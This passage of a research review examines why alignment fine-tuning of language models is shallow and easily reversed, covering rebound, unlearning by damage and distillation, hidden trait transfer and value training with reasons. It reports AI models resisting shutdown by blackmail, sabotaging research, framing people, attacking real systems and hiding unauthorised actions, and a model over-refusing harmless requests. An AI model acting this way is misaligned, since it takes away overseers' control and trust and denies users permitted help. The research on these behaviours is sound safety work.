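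The second experiment tested rebound. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. A higher starting score could explain the faster fall but not the worse final score. Perhaps 10,000 positive reviews also taught the model how film reviews are written, which made the negative ones easier to learn.

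Rebound was stronger in larger models among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. TinyLlama, an open model with about a billion parameters, also returned to its old behavior more quickly as pretraining went from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, even though the formula from the Vietnamese experiments implies that a model of that size should already have been losing plasticity by then.

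*Language Models Resist Alignment* also reports rebound when the order is reversed and models are trained first on negative reviews, then on positive ones, so the effect is not specific to good values. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which applies elasticity to individual training examples, describes a "restoring force" that grows as alignment moves a model further from its pretrained state. Unlike a stretched spring, which pulls back by itself, a fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again.

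### The rebound force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound through the individual steps of training. In their simplest case, each answer is a single token and training on one answer does not affect the score of any other. Let S be the probability that the model gives a frank answer. One step with learning rate η changes it by approximately

ΔS = ηS(1 − S)(drive + rebound)

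drive = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ

rebound = (1 − S)Σᵢ bᵢ² − SΣᵢ aᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i in the training data, aᵢ is its probability among the model's frank answers, and bᵢ is its probability among the flattering ones. The sums of squares measure how narrow each group of answers is. A group with a single reply has a sum of 1, and a group of ten equally likely replies has a sum of 0.1.

Suppose a model is frank 90% of the time, and its flattering answers are spread evenly over ten phrasings. If all its frank answers use one stock phrase, the rebound term is 0.01 − 0.9 = −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten phrasings, it is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The model trained to use one stock phrase should therefore lose its frankness much more easily.

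The formula has no term for pretraining. The rebound term appears because each step compares the training data with the model's current probabilities and pushes down whatever is already likely. If the training data matches the model's current answers, the two terms cancel and S does not change. The formula also works in both directions, so a model that nearly always flatters should be just as easy to reverse.

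Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on open base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on safe answers quickly returned to their original safety rate when trained on unsafe ones, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to give bad advice likewise recovered within a few steps of training on good advice. In another test, safety training used one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary refusals from another model, or refusals rewritten in ten styles. Among models with equal safety rates, those trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later training data was ordinary instructions. So a developer can make value training more durable by varying the answers, without a reset.

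The return to old behavior was also less complete than the safety rate suggested. Huang and colleagues reversed the safety training until the safety rate returned to its original level, then measured the probability the model gave to the safe answers. In one series of runs, the base model gave each token of those answers a typical probability of about 25%. After safety training and a full reversal, the figure was 32% for 128 steps of safety training and 35% for 1,024 steps. Some of the increase could come from the reversal itself, which also trained the model to answer harmful prompts. But models with longer safety training also relearned safe behavior faster. The reversal apparently hid the safety training, much as safety training may hide older behavior.

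The theory assumes that the overlaps between gradients stay roughly constant during fine-tuning, which excludes most feature learning. The experiments used very low learning rates, at most 0.000001, which makes this assumption more likely to hold. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in a language model, so they could only show that the models behaved as the theory predicts. They suggest that durable alignment probably requires training outside the conditions their theory describes.

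### Easy reversal and lost plasticity

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that lost plasticity keeps value fine-tuning shallow. A model that goes from safe to unsafe and back within a small training budget seems to have plenty of plasticity. The two-weight model also learned perfectly and still flattered business plans. Fine-tuning can be superficial because the training data leaves much of the old behavior untouched and gradient descent stops at a nearby solution, and restoring plasticity would change neither.

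The best reply is that a network may readily adjust what it has already learned but struggle to learn something new. Shachaf and colleagues prove that this can happen in an extreme case. If a deep linear network started pretraining with weights near zero, and the developer freezes its first layer before fine-tuning, the network can only learn multiples of its old function. In the two-weight example, it could compute c(3x₁ + x₂) for any number c. Training could weaken, reverse or restore the old response, but could never teach the network to compute x₁ − x₂. A relearning test would therefore show rapid change even though the network could only rescale its old function.

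Language models are not frozen in this way, but a milder version is possible. A model might switch easily between the flattering and frank personas it learned in pretraining, yet be slow to form a new way of judging what would help a writer. Dong's small models, which kept getting better at ordinary text while losing the ability to learn induction, may be an example. If value fine-tuning needs new features and the model can't form them, training would have to use the old ones, and the result would be shallow and easy to reverse.

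To test this reply, an experimenter could give two learning tasks to early and late pretraining checkpoints of the same model, after identical value fine-tuning. One task would be to return to flattery. The other would be to follow an invented rule for reviewers that depends on a distinction no probe can read from the model's activations. The rule should require little prior knowledge, because later checkpoints know more. The possible explanations predict different results:

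| Explanation | Late checkpoint's return to flattery | Late checkpoint's learning of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of plasticity | Slower | Slower |
| Loss only along new directions | As fast or faster | Slower |
| No loss of plasticity | As fast or faster | As fast or faster |

The TinyLlama experiments measured something like the first task, and the Vietnamese experiments come close to measuring the second, but apparently nobody has run both kinds of test on the same checkpoints. If the new rule alone became harder to learn, the experimenter could apply a method such as FIRE to the late checkpoint and repeat the value fine-tuning. The restored model should learn the new rule faster. If it still returned to flattery as quickly as before, the fine-tuning would not have used the recovered plasticity to replace the old computation.

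## Damaging a network and retraining it on outputs

UNDO, an unlearning method from Lee and colleagues, is the closest thing to a test of the proposal in language models. It damages a trained network and then retrains it on a teacher model's outputs. The researchers measured how quickly unwanted abilities returned. These abilities were Korean, arithmetic and dangerous technical knowledge, so any conclusion about values requires a further inference.

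### Matching outputs without removing an ability

In the experiment that led to this method, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than a randomly initialized student trained on the same English-only teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates on each model and compared the fastest relearning from each, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the gap. They got the same result with a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four arithmetic operations and was then trained to match the outputs of a model that could only add and subtract.

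Real models have no English-only counterpart to copy, so the next experiment used ordinary unlearning to make the teacher. One technique, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on Korean text while preserving its performance on English. After 100 steps, the bilingual model's loss on Korean had risen from 3.5 to 12.4, about the same as a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. Its English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A little Korean training undid this suppression. But a randomly initialized student trained on the suppressed model's outputs took much longer to learn Korean, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen Korean.

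The student's resistance to relearning seemed to depend on how well the teacher had kept one ability while losing the other. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt left a teacher that solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. A different technique left one that solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student relearned multiplication and division more easily.

### UNDO step by step

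Training a random student costs roughly as much as pretraining. UNDO saves some of that cost by damaging the network only partly:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning technique. The suppressed model becomes the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and change every weight θ in the copy to (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise of the kind that initializes a new network, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise.
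3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's next-token probabilities until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The second step is shrink-and-perturb written in different symbols. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4θ + 0.06N. A weight of 0.050 with a noise value of −0.030 becomes 0.0200 − 0.0018 = 0.0182, so nearly all of the change comes from shrinking. Setting both α and β to 1 gives a completely random network.

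The proposal would restore plasticity first and train values afterward, whereas UNDO suppresses the behavior before damaging the network, so the outputs used to retrain it no longer contain that behavior.

To compare settings, Lee and colleagues score robustness as

(P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

where each P is a model's performance on the unwanted material after relearning, and "filtered" means a model trained from scratch without that material. A score of 0 is no better than suppression alone, and 1 is as good as never having learned the ability. Robustness rose with α, and so did the number of training steps needed for the repair. For Korean the relationship was roughly linear, with a noticeable benefit at α = 0.2. For arithmetic the benefit became meaningful only at about 0.55. With α = 0.6, the repair took training on about 35% of the pretraining data for language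 and 20% for arithmetic.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute, measured in training steps. Each distillation step also runs the teacher, which by the usual rule of thumb adds about a third to the compute, so the real saving is smaller and could disappear at the upper end of the range. The larger advantage may be in labeling, because filtering requires sorting all the pretraining data, while UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01% of it.

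The amount of noise, β, mattered much less than α. More noise helped when α was only 0.1, but at most other settings β made little difference, and values below 1 usually worked at least as well as 1. So shrinking the weights did much of the damage by itself, even though normalization layers cancel part of its effect. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query by a key, so shrinking both weight matrices to 0.4 of their size shrinks the scores to 0.16 of theirs, unless the model also normalizes queries and keys. Suppose a head gave two tokens scores of 5 and 0, which put 99% of its attention on the first. Shrinking changes the scores to 0.8 and 0, and the first token's share falls to 69%. Shrinking can therefore disrupt a circuit that depends on precise attention, even without noise.

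### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to try to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They used α = 0.25 and no noise. UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn in every combination of subject and unlearning technique, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar tradeoff between robustness and ability, whereas UNDO had been clearly better than them in the small models.

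More damage would probably have removed more of the knowledge, but the researchers could not repair that much damage. The table shows MMLU accuracy after distillation, where guessing would score 25%.

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion on which Google had trained Gemma. If repairing Gemma took the same share of its pretraining data as repairing the small models did at α = 0.6, it would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford that, as the paper points out, but nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

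The lower MMLU score also makes the relearning result harder to interpret. A generally weaker model may learn everything more slowly, including biology, so some of its resistance to relearning could come from leftover damage rather than missing knowledge.

### Why the damage helps

Training a model to match outputs puts no pressure on computation that doesn't affect them. The bilingual model could still process Korean in its middle layers and flatten its predictions in its final layers.

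Damaging the network breaks its processing of both Korean and English. Retraining on the teacher's outputs then rebuilds only what the network needs to reproduce them. Matching the teacher's English predictions takes a great deal of knowledge about English, but the teacher guesses uniformly on Korean, which takes no knowledge of the language, so the Korean computation stays broken. In the two-weight model, shrinking the weights similarly weakened whatever the later training did not affect.

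This explanation doesn't involve plasticity, which Lee and colleagues did not measure. If the damage had mainly made the network better at learning, we would expect it to learn Korean faster, but it learned more slowly. UNDO is therefore evidence that destroying old computation can make a change deeper, but it provides little evidence about whether lost plasticity was the obstacle.

The explanation also implies that old computation will return if the retraining data require it. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, observed this in GPT-2-small. Given a sentence in which Mark and Rebecca go to a garden and Mark gives flowers to someone, the model should predict "Rebecca". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, some of which copy the right name to the output. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model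 on sentences of this kind that ended with the wrong name. After five passes through the data, the right name's score minus the wrong name's had fallen from an average of 3.55 to −11.06, and the copying heads were promoting the wrong name. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original circuit, with the same heads doing the same jobs, and made it stronger than before. A circuit for greater-than comparisons recovered in the same way.

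That study shows that a developer has to look carefully at what the repair data train the network to compute. But its damage was much milder than UNDO's. It came from fine-tuning on wrong answers and changed mainly the heads in the circuit, so much of the old structure may have survived to guide the recovery. A circuit might not re-form in the same place after every weight loses 60% of its value.

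### From Korean to flattery

Korean is unusually easy to isolate, since software can sort it from English almost perfectly, and a model that has lost Korean can respond to it with a uniform guess. A model's attitude toward its user, however, shows in nearly everything it writes, including how it reports a failed software test or corrects a student's homework, so the developer can't safely leave any large set of conversations alone. A uniform guess also wouldn't work as feedback on a short story. The developer has to replace a flattering verdict with a frank one, which the teacher model must be able to produce.

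The repair data are a bigger problem. In the Gemma test, 70% of the data came from educational web pages and Wikipedia, and most of the rest was chat data generated by other models. Ordinary text contains fan letters, book blurbs and job references, and predicting them requires representing how people flatter one another. A teacher that never flatters its user will still be able to predict flattery in such text, and a network trained on its predictions will learn to do the same. So the repair would rebuild a good part of the computation behind flattery, much as clean sentences restored the circuit in GPT-2-small.

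At best, then, UNDO could remove the connection between a model's knowledge of flattery and its own answers. That might be enough for good behavior. But this connection is probably much easier to relearn than a language, so the slow relearning of Korean is a poor guide to how long frankness would last.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) suggests a partial answer to the sorting problem. It describes how to repair a model that has become unsafe while learning a specialized skill. On harmful prompts, the student model learns from the original safe model. On prompts about the skill, it learns from the unsafe model, which is better at it. A developer could similarly use a frank teacher model for reviews and an older model for chemistry. Someone would still have to decide which prompts involve values, and a chemistry student's question about a botched experiment involves both values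 and chemistry.

### A teacher with shallow values

The frank teacher would have to come from ordinary value fine-tuning, which may have only superficial effects. For example, if the teacher is frank about stories but flatters people about their business plans, and the distillation prompts include both, the student will learn both habits.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question because the researchers used distillation to make models safer, not only to remove knowledge. One teacher received ordinary safety training after pretraining, and another, SafeLM, learned from safety material throughout pretraining. The students all started from SmolLM2, an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter base model, and none was damaged first. After distillation, they fine-tuned each student on harmless grade-school math problems and measured how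 often it complied with harmful requests. The last column averages four tests of general ability, taken before the math training.

| Model | Complied before math training | Complied after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with further safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48% |
| Student of the ordinarily trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48% |
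| Student of SafeLM, trained on SafeLM's responses | 0.3% | 15.5% | 47% |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on its own responses | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48% |

Distilling from the ordinarily trained teacher did not make safety last longer. This supports the worry about shallow teachers, although safety might have lasted longer in a fresh or damaged student.

The choice of responses mattered as much as the choice of teacher. In the last row, the student wrote its own responses and SafeLM supplied the target probabilities for each token. Shang and colleagues argue that this lets the teacher correct mistakes that the teacher itself would rarely make. Qi and colleagues had a similar reason for training models on responses that start badly. UNDO distills on existing text, so a version for values would probably need to include the student's own answers.

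Even the best student became unsafe when unsafe answers were added to its training data. When these replaced 10% of the math examples, it complied with 51% of harmful requests in a separate test, compared with 57% for the model with ordinary safety training. When they replaced 20% or more, the two models were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM complied with only 23% of requests at the 20% level. Like the bilingual model, the student probably retained much of what its original weights could do, even though its outputs had changed.

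Damaging SmolLM2 before distilling SafeLM into it would test this explanation directly. If old computation made the student easy to corrupt, a damaged student should stay safe through more training on the unsafe examples. No published study appears to have tried this, or to have used UNDO to change any other value.

### Hidden traits in the teacher's outputs

A damaged student is also a partial copy of its teacher, which may give it another way to pick up the teacher's unwanted traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud, Le and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's group told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. That copy often came to prefer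 owls too. They called this subliminal learning and reported that, with number sequences, it happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student have identical weights, and the teacher takes one training step on some task. The student never sees the task, but takes a step toward matching the teacher's outputs on something unrelated. The student's outputs on the task then change by approximately

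Δz = −c MMᵀg

where g is the gradient of the task loss with respect to those outputs, c is a positive constant, and M measures how strongly a change in the unrelated outputs carries over to the task outputs. The resulting change in the task loss is about −c‖Mᵀg‖², which can't be positive. To a first approximation, then, the student either gets better at the task or stays the same.

The derivation assumes that the two sets of weights stay close together. At α = 0.6 they are far apart, so heavy damage should reduce transfer by this route, while light damage may reduce it only a little. The Korean results are encouraging because the heavily damaged students were slow to relearn the language, even though the suppressed teacher still had hidden knowledge of it. Little of that knowledge can have reached them through the teacher's outputs.

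A general disposition may transfer more easily than a language. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B models to give harmful answers in a narrow area such as medical advice. Each model then taught a copy of the original Llama, using harmless prompts from other areas. When the teacher wrote the answers, the researchers filtered out any bad ones. On test questions, the teachers gave harmful answers 83% of the time and the original model 7%. The rate was 58% for students that imitated the teacher's text, 72% for students that matched its full probabilities, and 67% for students that wrote their own answers, with the teacher only scoring the tokens. With math problems as the prompts, all three student rates were between 24% and 32%.

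Those teachers misbehaved openly when asked the right question. UNDO's teacher would be frank in every situation the developer had tested, with the flattery hidden in its weights or confined to situations nobody had tried. It is less clear that such a trait would pass to a student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examines models that refuse requests only when a secret trigger appears. Students that learned from the teacher's text inherited little of this behavior, but students that learned from its token probabilities, as UNDO's do, could inherit substantially more. Training on text might therefore be safer for values, but it would provide a weaker signal for the repair.

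Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard version worked in only one of four models and failed for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a low-rank adapter. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favorite animals before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with an empty one.

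Feng and colleagues found that transfer fell as adapter rank rose when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, whereas Nief and colleagues had found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks. After training on about 26,000 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. Penalties that kept the weights small or close to their starting values also strengthened transfer.

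UNDO trains all the weights, which should limit subliminal learning. The high transfer rates that Askin and colleagues report come from low-rank adapters, so they may overstate the danger. But repairing a heavily damaged network takes an enormous amount of data, and more data strengthens the transfer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that a measure of the teacher's hidden trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 training examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Nobody has measured whether training all the weights or using more data would have the larger effect over billions of tokens.

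A developer could avoid the shared weights by choosing a student from a different model family. Shang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B as SafeLM's student. After math training, the student complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for the same model with ordinary safety training. But a different student would still have flattery learned in its own pretraining. Starting from random weights avoids both problems but gives up the savings that partial damage was meant to provide.

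## Teaching values earlier or with reasons

A distilled student can only learn the values its teacher expresses, so even UNDO depends on value training that works. Shallow value training has two possible explanations other than lost plasticity. The training may come too late, after pretraining has settled how the model judges a story or a request. Or the training data may include too little, such as frank reviews without any reasons for being frank. If either explanation is right, developers may be able to fix the problem without resetting any weights.

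### Critical learning periods

A child whose cataract is removed too late may never see well with that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs for varying lengths of time, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as for a network trained only on sharp images. Blur limited to a window of 40 passes did the most harm around pass 30 and almost none if it came much later.

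To find out what had changed, they measured how strongly the network's outputs depended on its weights. A small change δ to the weights shifts the output probabilities by an amount proportional to

δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. The sum of F's diagonal entries rose steeply early in training and then fell, and blur did the most damage while it was high. In networks that had trained on blurred images for 100 passes, this information was concentrated in the upper layers. The middle layers, which normally handle finer detail, stayed underdeveloped even after the images became sharp.

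The networks quickly recovered their normal accuracy after training with either of two other disturbances, upside-down images or scrambled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, perhaps because networks trained on blurred images learn that images have no fine detail.

Value fine-tuning mostly trains a network to give new answers to familiar inputs, so it is more like correcting scrambled labels than removing blur. On this evidence, it may have no critical period. It would be more like removing blur if frankness needed features that pretraining never formed, such as a representation of what would help a particular writer.

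Even where a critical period exists, its effects may be reversible. In the main blur experiment, the learning rate fell by 3% with every pass, so by the time a network saw its first sharp image after 100 passes, the rate was less than 5% of its starting value. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with an 18-layer network and reset the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended. This closed most of the gap, and it closed the gap entirely for networks that had started on just 1,000 images, the kind of warm start that Ash and Adams studied. Restarting at a higher rate helped more.

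Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, which seems to count against this explanation. But their rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, so the networks may never have taken large enough steps to recover.

The fix took 160 passes through all the data, so it is closer to retraining than to fine-tuning. In a language model, a high learning rate would also erase more of what the model has learned. Pawlak adds that a deficit affecting only some classes is harder to notice and responds less to the restart. Flattery may be more like that case than like a blur over every image, because it affects only some of what a model does.

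### Value data in pretraining

Some researchers want to avoid the problem by teaching values from the start of training. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose rewriting the whole training corpus as the experiences of a single narrator. The narrator might read about a scientist who faked data, for example, and reflect on the harm it did. The texts would progress from simple ideas to hard ethical dilemmas. The researchers expect this approach to make a model's skills and values difficult to separate, and they suspect that by the end of ordinary pretraining it may be too late for deep alignment. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments. Today's models would do the rewriting, so the corpus would inherit whatever values those models express.

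Experiments with value data in pretraining have been more modest. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. For some versions they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. They tested each model on 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the remaining questions tested whether the effect generalized.

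| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the misaligned choice 9% of the time on the covered situations, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It averaged 45% on seven ability tests, while the ordinary model averaged 49%.

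The benefit did not depend on starting early. Tice and colleagues trained another model on the good documents only at the very end, in an extra billion tokens split evenly between synthetic documents and earlier training text. After post-training, it made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout, which had been given about ten times as many. Late training also reduced ability less, with an average score of 47%.

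These results are weaker evidence about values than the percentages suggest. A multiple-choice question tests what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do in a long task. The safety data in post-training also mainly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the choices in the test. The ordinary model might have caught up if its post-training had covered the same situations.

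In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues varied the timing more systematically. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, the models saw only text rated safe. The material came from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a project that rewrote harmful web pages in safer forms, such as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is troubling.

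With ordinary sampling, the safest base models began training on this material after 20% or 60% of training. The model never trained on it was the least safe, even though all its training text was safe. After further training on grade-school math, the model with the 20% start held up best. Starting at the beginning was best only with a search method that discards continuations the model predicts will be flagged as harmful.

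Earlier starts made the models' internal activations separate safe text from harmful text more cleanly, but the earliest start did not produce the safest model, so a clearer internal distinction did not guarantee safer behavior. Average ability was between 35.6% and 37.2% in all four models, and highest with the earliest start. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. But if amount were all that mattered, the earliest start should have been the safest.

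In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show why removing bad text may not be enough. They trained small models on facts about invented drugs but left out every text that named a drug as a way to cause a particular harm. The models still read ordinary warnings about side effects and learned to look up drugs by their beneficial effects. When the researchers supplied the start of an answer, the models gave the harmful information in 31% of cases, apparently by combining what they had learned from the warnings with the ability to look up drugs by effect. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated this, but it cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%. Similarly, a model that knows what pleases people and how to write a review could probably flatter an author without having read a flattering review.

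Their alternative is to insert labels into the training text, one after every hundred words or so, that rate the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with or without labels, and then fine-tuned them with or without labels. The table shows how often each model continued a harmful answer when given the answer's first 20 characters.

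| Labels in pretraining | Labels in fine-tuning | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining alone had no effect here, while labels in fine-tuning alone produced about four-fifths of the full reduction. Using both lowered the average score on six knowledge tests only slightly, from 47.6% without labels to 46.8%.

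The early labels also made the behavior more durable. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, those that had learned the labels only in fine-tuning soon stopped using them. Models that had also seen labels in pretraining kept using them for longer, but only when the researchers mixed about 30 of their own examples into the harmful data and made every response begin with a label. Without these measures, the same kind of fine-tuning raised harmful compliance from 7% to 79.5%.

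The labels work mainly as a monitor. A model may write half a sentence of harmful instructions, label it unsafe and stop. The computation that produced the half sentence remains in the model, and Li and colleagues say their model loses the monitor when an attacker fine-tunes it without restrictions.

None of these experiments supports a strict deadline for teaching values. Value data introduced late worked nearly as well as early data in one study and sometimes better in another, and in the third, most of the benefit came from fine-tuning. But the late data in the first two studies was still documents used to train a base model, while most value fine-tuning uses conversations. The form and content of the data may matter more than the timing.

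### Reasons instead of examples

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behavior from Claude Sonnet 4 with several kinds of fine-tuning data. Their main score averages how often the model committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in invented scenarios.

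| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In every example in the second row, the AI resisted a temptation very similar to one in the test, yet the training had little effect. To get answers with reasons, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to give such reasons without them. Results were similar when the researchers compared equal numbers of examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

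The advice data resembled the test less. In each example, a user is tempted to break a rule or evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model only discusses what the user should do. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this final step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

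Models trained on the two best datasets scored about the same on the test, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training data. Models with similarly low test scores can therefore generalize very differently, particularly if developers have trained them on cases similar to the test.

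Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. In an unfamiliar scenario, the model acted as it had learned in pretraining that an AI in a dramatic story would act. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They tried to change those expectations directly by training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuning it as usual. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult everyday conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The documents also taught the constitution's content better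 than the same material rewritten as conversations.

Training affects a new situation only as far as that situation overlaps with the training data, as in the two-weight model. Reasons may therefore generalize further than examples, since one reason can apply to many situations. For instance, the explanation that false praise leaves people unable to improve their work applies to a business plan as much as to a short story.

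Training on very short statements can also have wide effects. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to agree with 45 statements of good character, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that expressed traits such as malice and sycophancy. During training, an algorithm searched for changes to the model's internal activations that would push it toward the wrong answer, and the model learned to answer correctly despite them. None of the 66 statements mentioned a harmful request, but the model's average error rate on sets of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%.

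The content of the statements mattered. One attack uses a program that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the model complies. The attack succeeded 26% of the time against the original model and 6% against the trained one. When the researchers reversed the desired answers, so that the model endorsed the bad traits, the attack succeeded 38% of the time.

Some of the improvement may be extra caution. The trained model refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, although it still answered 99% of ordinary ones. Its math score fell slightly, from 75.4% to 73.7%. The original model had already been through safety training, so the statements may have strengthened an existing persona. The same method helped much less on Llama 2.

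By May 2026, when *Teaching Claude Why* came out, Anthropic had already applied its methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

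Both accounts can be right, because one dataset can generalize much further than another and still leave many situations uncovered. Kutasov and colleagues compared datasets on a limited set of tests, which they say cannot rule out harmful behavior elsewhere.

### Better data and old computation

The fine-tuning runs in *Teaching Claude Why* are evidence against lost plasticity as the main obstacle, at least for that behavior. The runs that ended at 15% and 3% both started from Claude Sonnet 4, with no weights reset or noise added. If the model had been unable to learn better behavior, adding reasons to the answers should not have helped so much. Similarly, the preference training in *Value Drifts* moved a model's values clearly only when the data contained a difference in values.

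Loss of plasticity could still limit value fine-tuning with better data. It might help explain the 19% blackmail rate left after training on documents and stories, or the narrow changes that Lindsey describes. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure plasticity or try their data on a model with restored plasticity, so we can't tell from their results whether restoring it would have helped further.

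Wider generalization also does not show that training replaced the old computation, because a model could still work out the blackmail plan before rejecting it. In one published example, a model trained on the advice data lists blackmail as its first option, explains why it would be wrong, and decides to comply with the shutdown. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so the new character had apparently not fully replaced whatever the model represented before.

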